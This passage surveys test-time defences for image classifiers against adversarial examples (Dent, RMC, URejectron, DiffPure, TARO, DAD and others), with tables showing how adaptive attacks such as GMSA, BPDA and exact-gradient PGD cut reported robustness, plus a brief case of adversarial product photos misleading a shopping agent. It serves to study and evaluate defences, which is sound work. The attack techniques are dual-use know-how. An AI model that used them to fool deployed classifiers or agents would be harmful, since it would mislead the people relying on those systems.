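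The two attacks differed most on DANN, which trains a network from scratch for each test batch. It uses labelled training images and unlabelled test images together, so that the network's internal features look alike for both. On CIFAR-10, DANN's robust accuracy was 54.0% under the Fixed Point Attack and 5.5% under GMSA with the average loss.

### Dent under the new attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Dent+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using its original settings and seven adversarially trained networks. The table gives robust accuracy for four of these networks. The fourth column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks when the images arrived in their natural order.

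| Network | Static, AutoAttack | Dent+, AutoAttack run on it directly | Dent+, strongest attack | Dent+, strongest attack, images sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Hendrycks | 51.8% | 77.2% | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 35.0% |

In the natural order, the gain on the Carmon network shrank from 22.8 points to 1.1. Across all seven networks, the effect of Dent+ ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Even the small gains may be partly due to the difference in attacks, since only the static figures come from AutoAttack.

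Plain PGD on the static model defeated Dent just as effectively as GMSA, leaving 58.4% accuracy on the Carmon network against 58.5% for GMSA. AutoAttack, also computed on the static model, left 61.7%. Chen and colleagues had designed their PGD attack to produce confident mistakes. They ran it 14 times per image, five times towards any wrong label and once towards each of the nine wrong classes, and kept the result for which the model gave a wrong class the highest probability.

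This fits what entropy minimisation does. AutoAttack succeeds as soon as the predicted label changes, so some of its examples may lie just across the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the model can restore the correct label. A confident mistake lies further from the boundary, and Dent's update after the attack only reinforces it, as Tent's entropy step would.

The last column of the table shows results against an attacker who also chooses the order of the inputs. This attacker collects up to 256 images, perturbs them, sorts them by class and sends them in batches of 128. Dent+ then did worse than the static model on all seven networks, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Chen and colleagues say that this attack completely breaks Dent, although robust accuracy stayed above zero because the adversarially trained networks underneath still resisted many attacks.

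The likely cause is the term that rewards varied predictions. A sorted batch of 128 contains about five of the ten classes. If the model labels every image correctly and confidently, the average entropy is 0 and H(p̄) is ln 5, so the objective is about −1.61. If the model instead confidently spreads the same images evenly over all ten classes, the objective is −ln 10, or about −2.30, which is a better score even though half the labels must be wrong. The term protects Dent+ from collapse but assumes varied batches, and an attacker who controls the order of the images can violate that assumption.

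Wang and colleagues had ruled this out in their threat model, where the attacker perturbs a fixed set of inputs. That assumption is reasonable for a service where the attacker is an outsider who supplies one image in a thousand and can't control the order, but not for one where the attacker is a customer who uploads whole batches.

### RMC: retraining on similar images

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), a defence from 2020. RMC stores the labelled training images and adversarial versions of them. It processes new images one at a time, finding the 1,024 stored images whose internal features are closest to those of the new image. It then trains the network further on these neighbours, classifies the new image, and keeps the updated network for the next one. Because RMC needs labelled data after deployment, it does not meet the strict definition of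 a test-time defence.

On CIFAR-10, RMC gave an ordinary network a robust accuracy of 97.6% against PGD computed on the original network, but when the attacker simulated the adaptation, accuracy fell to 8.5% under the Fixed Point Attack and 8.0% under GMSA. The 97.6% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 93.1%, probably because RMC's stored adversarial images were also generated with PGD. A test image perturbed by PGD would therefore be close to training images with similar perturbations and correct labels.

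RMC made an adversarially trained network less robust. The static model had a robust accuracy of 44.3%, and RMC lowered it to 39.6% under GMSA. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

An extended version, RMC+, was harder to break. In an earlier paper, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked it with access to the network's state after 100 earlier images. With an ordinary base network, RMC+ had a robust accuracy of 75.1% under PGD and 60.7% under the Fixed Point Attack, so it would have looked successful if they had tested only those attacks, but its accuracy fell to 4.8% under GMSA with the minimum loss.

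### URejectron: permission to refuse

Dent and RMC have to label every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the defender refuse some inputs, but also lets the attacker submit anything, with no perturbation budget. Without refusals, no defence could succeed in this setting, because an attacker who finds one misclassified image can send it repeatedly. The defender also needs to see the test inputs together, because one copy of that image may look normal, while thousands of near-copies are suspicious.

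The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier h on labelled data. It then searches for another classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. The training data doesn't determine the label where the two disagree, so the algorithm refuses to classify those inputs. It repeats the search until no remaining classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

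The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule is one of the classifiers the algorithm can choose. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, the correct rule would agree with h on the training examples but disagree on those inputs, so the search would not have stopped. The algorithm refuses few unaltered inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never refuses.

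With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of mislabelled inputs and the share of original inputs refused are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 5.9%. With d = 1,000,000, a realistic value for a large neural network, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

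URejectron chooses which inputs to refuse without using labels. In its simplest form, it trains a network to tell training images from test images and refuses the ones that are clearly test images. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on handwritten letters, with an attacker who took one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable threshold, URejectron refused most of the copies and few of the normal letters.

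Chen and colleagues applied the same simple form to German traffic signs, using a ResNet-18. It worked against PGD, but another standard attack, which searches for very small perturbations, produced images that URejectron accepted and the classifier got wrong. URejectron also rejected every image in a set that was slightly brighter than usual, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly. Rejecting these images doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees acceptance only for inputs from the original source, but it would make the defence hard to use wherever the lighting changes.

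### Retraining with private randomness

One defence, transductive adversarial training, did hold up in Chen and colleagues' tests. The defender waits for the test batch, then adversarially trains a network from scratch with fresh random numbers. An attacker can train networks the same way but can't know the exact network that will label the batch. Chen and colleagues attacked ten such networks at once and tested the perturbed images on an eleventh.

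On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 54.1% under the strongest attack, compared with 45.3% for a static adversarially trained network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rose from 86.6% to 94.3%. The defence requires a full round of adversarial training for every batch, which took 110 passes through the training set in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The CIFAR-10 margin may also be smaller than it seems. Accuracy was 72.1% under AutoAttack on a single network and 18 points lower when the attack targeted ten networks, so targeting more might lower it further.

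It is doubtful whether this defence learns anything from the test images. It retrains the network when they arrive, but the whole gain over the static network could come from keeping the new parameters secret. The attacker has the static network's exact parameters but must attack the retrained network using only related networks.

Chen and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that learning from the inputs can help in principle. They studied a simple problem with two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points, and too little training data to locate the clouds precisely. For any ε below 1/3, they constructed cases where every fixed model has an error of at least (1 − ε)/2, while a defender who sees the perturbed input first has an error of at most ε. When ε is 0.1, these bounds are 45% and 10%. The defender builds two classifiers, which firmly assign the new point to different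 classes, and keeps the one that does better on held-out labelled data. This takes less data than training a fixed model that is accurate everywhere, because the defender only has to classify this one point correctly.

The same paper tried the idea on images by combining adversarial training with DANN's matching of training and test features. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.1% to 53.5%. Retraining without the matching later reached similar accuracy, though in a different set-up, so the matching may have contributed little.

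Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *Two Heads are Better than One*. Their defence, TLDR, retrains the network with private randomness on the labelled training images and on the test images, which it labels with the network's own predictions. It then refuses any image whose label changes under a further small perturbation. They also adapted GMSA to look for mistakes that the defence will accept. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9%, but this counts refusing a perturbed image as a success. TLDR refused 20.8% of the images, so the share that received the true label could be as low as 53.1%.

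Palumbo and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without refusals, robust accuracy was 51.6% whether or not the retraining used the test images. With refusals, using the test images raised robust accuracy from 72.5% to 73.9%. On MNIST, using the test images lowered robust accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7% with refusals and from 93.5% to 90.0% without them.

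## Nine test-time defences re-tested by attackers who know them

While Chen and colleagues were testing defences that learn from whole batches, Croce and colleagues did a companion study of nine defences that mostly treat each image on its own. All nine run an iterative computation for every prediction. Seven purify the image, and two act inside the model.

The attacker in this study has white-box access to the classifier and to any extra network the defence uses, but can't see the random numbers the defence draws. The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for eight defences and 2/255 for the ninth, whose developers had reported their best result at that size. Croce and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, in most cases by combining APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, with other known techniques.

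### Purifying an image with a self-supervised task

A self-supervised task is one that needs no labels. Shi, Holtz and Mishne trained a classifier f to label images and also to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, a₁(x) and a₂(x). The loss for this second task is

‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂

A defender can compute this loss for any incoming image and lower it in the hope that this also undoes an adversarial perturbation. The defender limits how far the image may change and takes five gradient steps to lower the loss within that limit. After repeating this for eleven different limits, the defender classifies the version with the lowest loss. Each prediction therefore needs 110 forward and backward passes through the network before the final one, and Croce and colleagues measured a running time 518 times that of the static model.

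The developers reported a robust accuracy of 51.02% against perturbations computed on the static model with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. In their tests, FGSM was often stronger than PGD. This should have been a warning, because PGD takes the same kind of step many times and ought to do at least as well.

Croce and colleagues attacked the whole procedure with BPDA. They took the gradient at every intermediate image the purifier produced, not only at the final purified image, and averaged the results. This pushes the whole purification path towards a wrong class. After 1,000 iterations, robust accuracy was 3.7%.

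### Reversing an attack by restoring a contrastive objective

Mao and colleagues assumed that natural images have structure that an attack disturbs and a defender can restore. They measured this structure with a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar internal representations and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. A small network computes these representations from the static model's activations. For each input, the defender makes four randomly altered copies, compares them with copies of other images, and takes 40 gradient steps on the input to lower the loss. The static model then labels the result.

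The developers computed attacks on the static model and transferred them to the defended one. Robust accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under an older attack, although AutoAttack is normally stronger. Croce and colleagues traced this to a default setting: AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a model or the model was already wrong. A perturbation that narrowly failed against the static model might well have fooled the defended one, but it is never tried. Suppose the static model labels 880 of 1,000 clean images correctly and AutoAttack fools it on 280 of them. The other 720 images then reach the defended model unaltered, so the test mostly measures clean accuracy.

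Robust accuracy was 63.9% under a transfer attack that kept all APGD perturbations, whether or not they had succeeded. Croce and colleagues then attacked the full defence, using BPDA for the 40 steps and averaging the gradient over 16 random runs. Robust accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the static model's 59.4%. It was 56.4% when the random numbers were fixed, so randomness accounted for about two points.

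The released code also took the "other images" from the batch under attack. When Croce and colleagues used a separate set that the attacker could not see, the defence no longer improved on the static model, even against transferred perturbations. But they had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit on one processor, which may have weakened the defence.

### Raising confidence in the first answer

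Alfarra and colleagues call their defence an anti-adversary because it changes the image in the opposite direction to an attack. The static model first predicts a label ŷ for the image. The defender then takes two gradient steps on the image to produce a new image x' with a lower loss L(f(x'), ŷ), which makes the model more confident in ŷ. The model then classifies x'.

If the first answer was wrong, these steps reinforce it, much as the entropy step in Tent and Dent does. The defended model has almost the same boundaries between classes as the static one, so it can't be more robust. It can look more robust because the steps flatten the loss that an attacker tries to increase. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's confidence in that class. This is −0.4 at 60% confidence but −0.000001 at 99.9999%, where rounding errors can swamp it.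 Attacks that use the model's probabilities instead of gradients have the same difficulty.

Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it left both the defended and static models with 66.6% robust accuracy, compared with the 79.2% in the original paper. The developers had also tried attacks of this type, but these had barely worked, lowering accuracy from 88.0% to 86.0% on both models. Perturbations computed on the static model with APGD were stronger than RayS and left both models with 63.7%.

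### Results for all nine

Of the other six defences, two act inside the model. Kang and colleagues insert a layer that solves a differential equation and is meant to damp small disturbances. Chen, Li and Zhang correct the activations at each layer to bring them closer to patterns found in training images. The remaining four change the image. Wu and colleagues raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that this changes wrong predictions more easily than correct ones. Hwang, Lee and Rhee train a second network to recognise adversarial examples and alter the image until that network classifies it as clean. Qian and colleagues do something similar in one step. Yoon, Hwang and Lee add random noise to the image and remove it with a model of clean images.

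| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Static model | Running time against static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Chen, Li and Zhang (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
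| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The 34.5% for Chen, Li and Zhang comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, since the original paper reported about 50%.

Five of the nine defences ran on a static model that was already robust. None of the five improved it, and four made it worse. Three of those four losses are only one or two points, or 10 to 20 images in 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that these defences don't help than that they do harm. Wu's defence made no difference on two other static models. Hwang's defence had a clearer loss, of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

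Most of the original tests relied on perturbations computed for the static model. Hwang's defence scored 56.0% against these and 43.8% against a direct attack. Kang's scored 60.9% when AutoAttack generated the transferred images and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used APGD instead. Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible because the attacker would have to differentiate through the search for the corrections. Croce and colleagues ran the search, treated the resulting corrections as constants and took the gradient of the final prediction alone. This approximation lowered robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with ordinary PGD and to 5.6% with APGD.

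Only Yoon's defence gives a substantial gain, from 0% to 33.7%. It makes ten noisy copies of the input, denoises each in ten steps and averages the predictions. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, eight times the largest change the attacker can make. The developers had tested the defence with BPDA, although every step was differentiable. Croce and colleagues instead used the true gradient, averaged over 200 random runs. Adversarial training achieves well above 33.7% with no extra computation per prediction.

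### Recommendations for evaluation

Croce and colleagues turned these experiences into advice for anyone who tests such a defence:

1. Transfer perturbations from the static model and from other models, including those that failed to fool the model they came from.
2. Check with black-box attacks that the defended model is more robust than the static one. They suggest RayS and Square, an attack that uses the model's scores.
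3. Attack the full defence with strong white-box methods, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients vanish or don't exist, try several approximations, including the average over intermediate images that defeated Shi's defence.
5. Average over the defence's randomness, or remove it by fixing the random numbers.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and be suspicious if it turns out weaker than a generic one.

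They also want developers to report both a defence's robustness and how much computation it needs. The best attack differed from one defence to the next, so they could not offer a standard test.

Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising. Their results refute nine implementations but leave open whether some other computation at test time could help. They suggest that the extra computation might even become an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more. Averaging over 200 runs of Yoon's defence, which is itself 176 times slower than the static model, takes a lot of computation, but this did not save the defence.

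### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

DiffPure appeared in 2022, too late for the study to test it, and it became the most prominent input purifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built it from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images and can generate new images by starting from pure noise. The defender first adds a moderate amount of noise:

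x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is random noise with variance 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

When pixel values range from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063. With α = 0.9, the formula shrinks such a change to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.316, about five times as large. The noise hides changes to individual pixels, but large shapes remain visible because they extend over many pixels. The diffusion model then fills in plausible fine detail. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the image. In *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a later purifier, clean accuracy fell steadily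 and robustness rose steadily as noise increased.

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using a classifier without adversarial training. But their attack used an approximate gradient, because computing the exact one requires differentiating through dozens of denoising steps, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most processors have.

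Later attackers solved the memory problem with gradient checkpointing. They save only the image after each denoising step, then compute the gradient by working backwards and recomputing one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant however many steps there are.

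### How far DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier code that was supposed to compute exact gradients. In some of it, for instance, rounding made the backward computation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. The table gives estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifiers and samples of test images differ somewhat between estimates.

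| Test | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with full gradients, averaged over noise | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Re-evaluation with 100 denoising steps | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact gradients, prediction based on 50 purifications | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
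| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, all 10 purifications must give the true label | 17.19% |

Much of the gap between the last two figures comes from the rule for counting a success. DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same image can receive different labels. If a perturbed image has a 20% chance of a wrong label on each purification, a test with one purification counts it as robust four times out of five. Over ten purifications, the chance of at least one wrong label is 89%, while the chance that more than half are wrong is only 0.6%.

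The strict rule, which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DiffHammer*, applies when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with login attempts. The majority vote is for a defender who purifies each image ten times. Two separate groups put DiffPure at around 40% when the prediction combines many purifications, which is probably the fairest single figure for its resistance to an ordinary attack. That is better than the roughly 0% of an unprotected network, but the adversarially trained networks in the 2022 study reached about 63%.

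The pattern is the same on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For a ResNet-50 classifier, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%, and Du and colleagues measured 22% on a sample of 100 images.

BPDA, which defeated many earlier purifiers, hardly works against diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues measured 86.08% robust accuracy for DiffPure when the attacker used BPDA and 41.76% when the attacker used PGD with exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA treating the purifier as if it did nothing. That approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images. A developer who tests a diffusion purifier only with BPDA will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness. The robust accuracy of an older purifier based on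 an energy function likewise fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.08% under exact gradients.

### Randomness and compression

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that DiffPure moves perturbed images further from the clean originals, contrary to the intuitive account that it brings them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between adversarial images and their clean originals, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards.

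They found that purification draws nearby images together if the random numbers stay fixed, shrinking a cloud of slightly altered copies from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. This makes the classifier more robust because a perturbation changes its input less. If the random numbers vary, the cloud expands to a radius of 3.28, and the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for widely scattered outputs.

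Liu and Wei cite a test in which DiffPure's robust accuracy was 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers it used. More than half of the roughly 40% robust accuracy that remains under strong attacks therefore seems to depend on the attacker not knowing these numbers. A defender can reasonably keep them secret, but Liu and Wei also found that averaging the gradient over random draws does not fully compensate for the randomness, so a better attack may still lower the 40% figure.

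The majority vote fails against smoother perturbations. PGD changes each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and DiffPure's noise hides such changes well. Kassis and colleagues produced smoother changes by passing the image through a series of filters whose weights the attacker learns separately for each pixel. They replaced the usual perturbation budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person. Against this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy by majority vote was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

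These figures are not comparable with those for a budget of 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more. The weakness is also not limited to diffusion models. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy under this attack was 0.78%. The weakness still undercuts the argument that a purifier should handle unfamiliar attacks better than adversarial training because it never trains on a particular attack.

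### Newer purifiers

Some later purifiers repeatedly adjust the image z to lower an objective G:

z ← z − η∇G(z)

An attacker who wants the exact gradient needs the derivative of this step, I − η∇²G(z), where I is the identity. Common software treats ∇G as a constant by default, which removes the second term and leaves only the identity. The attacker is then using the crudest form of BPDA without knowing it.

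This mistake has produced some of the largest errors in the field. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so the attacker's whole gradient passes through the term that the software drops. Its developers reported robust accuracies above 92%. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 25.78% by majority vote for one of the two classifiers and 2.73% under the strict rule. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) made the same correction for CLIPure, a purifier for the image-text model CLIP, and its robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0%.

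Wesego and Rooshenas nevertheless defend this type of purifier. In their own method, TARO, the defender adds noise to the current image at a high and a low level and denoises both copies. The high-noise result u_c has lost more of the perturbation but also more detail, and the low-noise result u_f has kept more of both. The defender moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats the process. With γ at 1.5, the target goes beyond u_f and exaggerates the detail that the high-noise version lacks.

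TARO's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.27% against PGD with an approximate gradient, but 71.09% when the attacker differentiated through the whole optimisation. A version with a second model, trained on adversarial perturbations, scored 87.50% against the full-gradient attack. It also scored 90.10% against the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%.

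If these results hold, they are far better than anything in the 2022 study, and Wesego and Rooshenas knew how earlier evaluations had gone wrong when they ran their tests. The results still call for caution because the samples were small, with 128 images for the fuller attack and 64 for the low-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack also averaged its gradients over only 20 random draws, while Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10. The 17-point drop for the basic version shows how much the results still depend on the choice of gradient.

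Testing standards have since risen. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which introduces another purifier, uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 random draws, on the grounds that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. These overestimates may be due less to AutoAttack than to the gradients people gave it, since Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack to obtain the 17.19% in the table.

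Researchers have also begun to put diffusion purifiers in front of AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose among five products on a shopping page after an attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel. A purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept robust accuracy at 85.0%. Simple measures such as JPEG compression kept it at 40.0% at most when set to reduce clean accuracy no more than the purifier did.

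Lin and colleagues had to run the purifier on overlapping tiles of each image. Shrinking the whole image to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects, as the purifier's original code does, lowered accuracy on clean questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, while tiling lowered it by 4.0.

The attacker in the shopping test knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the 85.0% is the same kind of figure as those that fell in the 2022 study. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with a similar agent, that indicates how much knowing the defence can matter. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attacker who took the compression into account raised it to 53.3%.

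## DAD: detecting and correcting adversarial inputs without training data

DiffPure does not change the classifier, but it needs a diffusion model trained on similar images. Such a model is easy to find for CIFAR-10 but much harder for medical scans or private photographs of faces. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) aims to defend a pretrained classifier without its training data or any statistics of that data, a setting known as data-free. The method needs access to the classifier's logits.

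DAD combines a detector with a correction step and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector judges whether each input is adversarial. Inputs it considers clean go straight to the classifier, while the correction step removes fine detail from the others before the classifier labels them.

### Training a detector on unrelated images

A detector normally learns from clean and adversarial versions of the training images, which this defender doesn't have. Nayak and colleagues train one on other images and then transfer it:

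1. Train a substitute classifier on any labelled public dataset. The main experiments used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.
2. Attack the substitute with PGD to get adversarial versions of these images.
3. Train a detector with three small layers to tell, from the substitute's logits alone, whether an image is clean or adversarial.
4. Attach the detector to the classifier that needs protection, and adapt it using unlabelled test inputs.

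A defender who can download a finished detector can skip the first three steps. The method relies on attacks affecting the logits of different classifiers in similar ways, even when the images have nothing in common. The results support this assumption. With AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector that started from TinyImageNet recognised 91.42% of adversarial inputs, and one that started from handwritten digits recognised 86.08%.

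### Adapting the detector without labels

The adaptation step borrows its loss from SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* and Sheng and colleagues later applied to backdoored classifiers. In DAD, the classifier and the detector's last layer stay fixed, and the detector's other layers change to minimise

L = L_ent − δ · L_div + λ · L_pseudo

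with δ = 0.8 and λ = 0.3.

L_ent is the average entropy of the detector's predictions, as in Tent. On its own, this term would allow the detector to classify every input as clean.

L_div, the entropy of the average prediction, guards against this collapse, as it does in Dent+. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when the detector classifies half the inputs as adversarial.

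L_pseudo is meant to correct predictions that the entropy term would otherwise reinforce. It trains the detector on pseudo-labels, which are guesses that take the place of true labels. They come from how the inputs cluster:

1. Compute a centre for "clean" and a centre for "adversarial". Each is an average of all the inputs' internal features, weighted by the probability the detector gives to that answer.
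2. Label each input according to the centre whose direction is closest to its own, as measured by cosine similarity.
3. Recompute the centres from these labels, and label the inputs again.

Suppose three inputs have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.4), and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.55 of being adversarial. The entropy term pushes the third input's prediction towards "adversarial". The clean centre is at about (0.90, 0.19) and the adversarial centre is at about (0.38, 0.72). The third input has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the clean centre and 0.79 to the adversarial centre, so its pseudo-label is "clean", which pulls the prediction back towards "clean".

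### Correcting a flagged image

The correction step uses a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry fine detail and, in many attacks, much of the perturbation. With the lowest frequencies laid out in the centre, the defender can keep only those within a radius r and transform the result back into an image. A smaller radius removes more of the perturbation but also more of the object.

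DAD chooses the radius separately for each image. It tries 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and computes two scores at each radius:

- **Similarity** is the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the filtered image and the input, scaled from 0 to 1. It stands for how much useful detail remains.
- **Contamination** is the share of ten predictions on the filtered image that match the label of the unfiltered input. If the classifier still gives the attacker's label, the perturbation has probably survived. The ten predictions can differ because dropout switches off random neurons each time.

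The search continues as long as similarity exceeds contamination, and the defender uses the last radius where it did. The following invented scores are for a picture of a cat that an attack has made the classifier label "dog".

| Radius | Similarity | "Dog" predictions out of ten | Contamination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.1 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.1 | Continue |
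| 8 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.3 | Continue |
| 10 | 0.85 | 9 | 0.9 | Stop |

The defender filters the image at radius 8. The classifier will probably no longer output "dog", but nothing in the procedure favours "cat" over any other class.

Standard ResNets contain no dropout, and Nayak and colleagues don't mention adding any. Without it, all ten predictions are the same and contamination is either 0 or 1. The search then keeps as much detail as it can while the label still differs from the original. This is harmful when the detector flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, because any different label is wrong.

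### Results on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

In the main result, DAD raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 37.37% against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. The table shows this and several other results, all using a ResNet-18 and a detector that started from TinyImageNet. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and IFGSM applies FGSM repeatedly.

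| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, static | Clean accuracy, DAD | Robust accuracy, static | Robust accuracy, DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 93.07% | 93.05% | 0% | 37.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 93.07% | 89.01% | 0.45% | 36.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | IFGSM | 93.07% | 85.49% | 5.9% | 35.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 90.31% | 90.09% | 2.95% | 21.29% |
| MNIST | AutoAttack | 99.29% | 90.29% | 0% | 33.19% |

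Clean accuracy depends on the attack because the detector adapts to a different set of inputs each time. The smallest loss was 0.02 points, and the loss on MNIST was nine points.

Correction limits robust accuracy more than detection does. When Nayak and colleagues sent every AutoAttack image on CIFAR-10 to the correction step, as a perfect detector would, accuracy was only 40.25%. Choosing the radius per image helped, since accuracy was 24.82% with a random radius and 22.37% with a fixed radius of 4. On MNIST, however, the fixed radius gave 48.76%, compared with 45.81% when the radius was chosen per image.

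Nayak and colleagues compare DAD's 37.37% with scores of 38.5% to 54.4% for five defences that use training data. The comparison is biased towards DAD, because an attack on an adversarially trained model targets the defence itself, while the attack on DAD targeted only the undefended classifier.

### DAD++: more correction for more suspicious inputs

*DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) reduces the damage from false alarms by replacing the detector's yes-or-no decision with its probability p that an image is clean. Every image goes through the radius search, but the final radius is at least p times the image's width.

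For an image 32 pixels wide, a p of 0.9 gives a minimum radius of 28.8, which keeps all the frequencies and leaves the image unchanged. A p of 0.1 gives a minimum of 3.2, so the search usually sets the radius. The method therefore removes less detail when the detector is less confident.

The table compares the two versions. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

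| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, static | DAD | DAD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 93.36% | 89.55% / 35.34% | 91.42% / 33.55% |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 70.34% | 61.61% / 35.68% | 66.97% / 36.46% |
| CUB | PGD | 75.33% | 63.05% / 30.60% | 70.97% / 28.93% |
| CUB | AutoAttack | 75.33% | 67.16% / 33.41% | 73.30% / 32.81% |

DAD++ recovered more than half of the clean accuracy that DAD had lost on CUB, while losing less than two points of robust accuracy. Starting the detector from a better dataset also helped. With photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.13 points, and robust accuracy against PGD was 36.88%.

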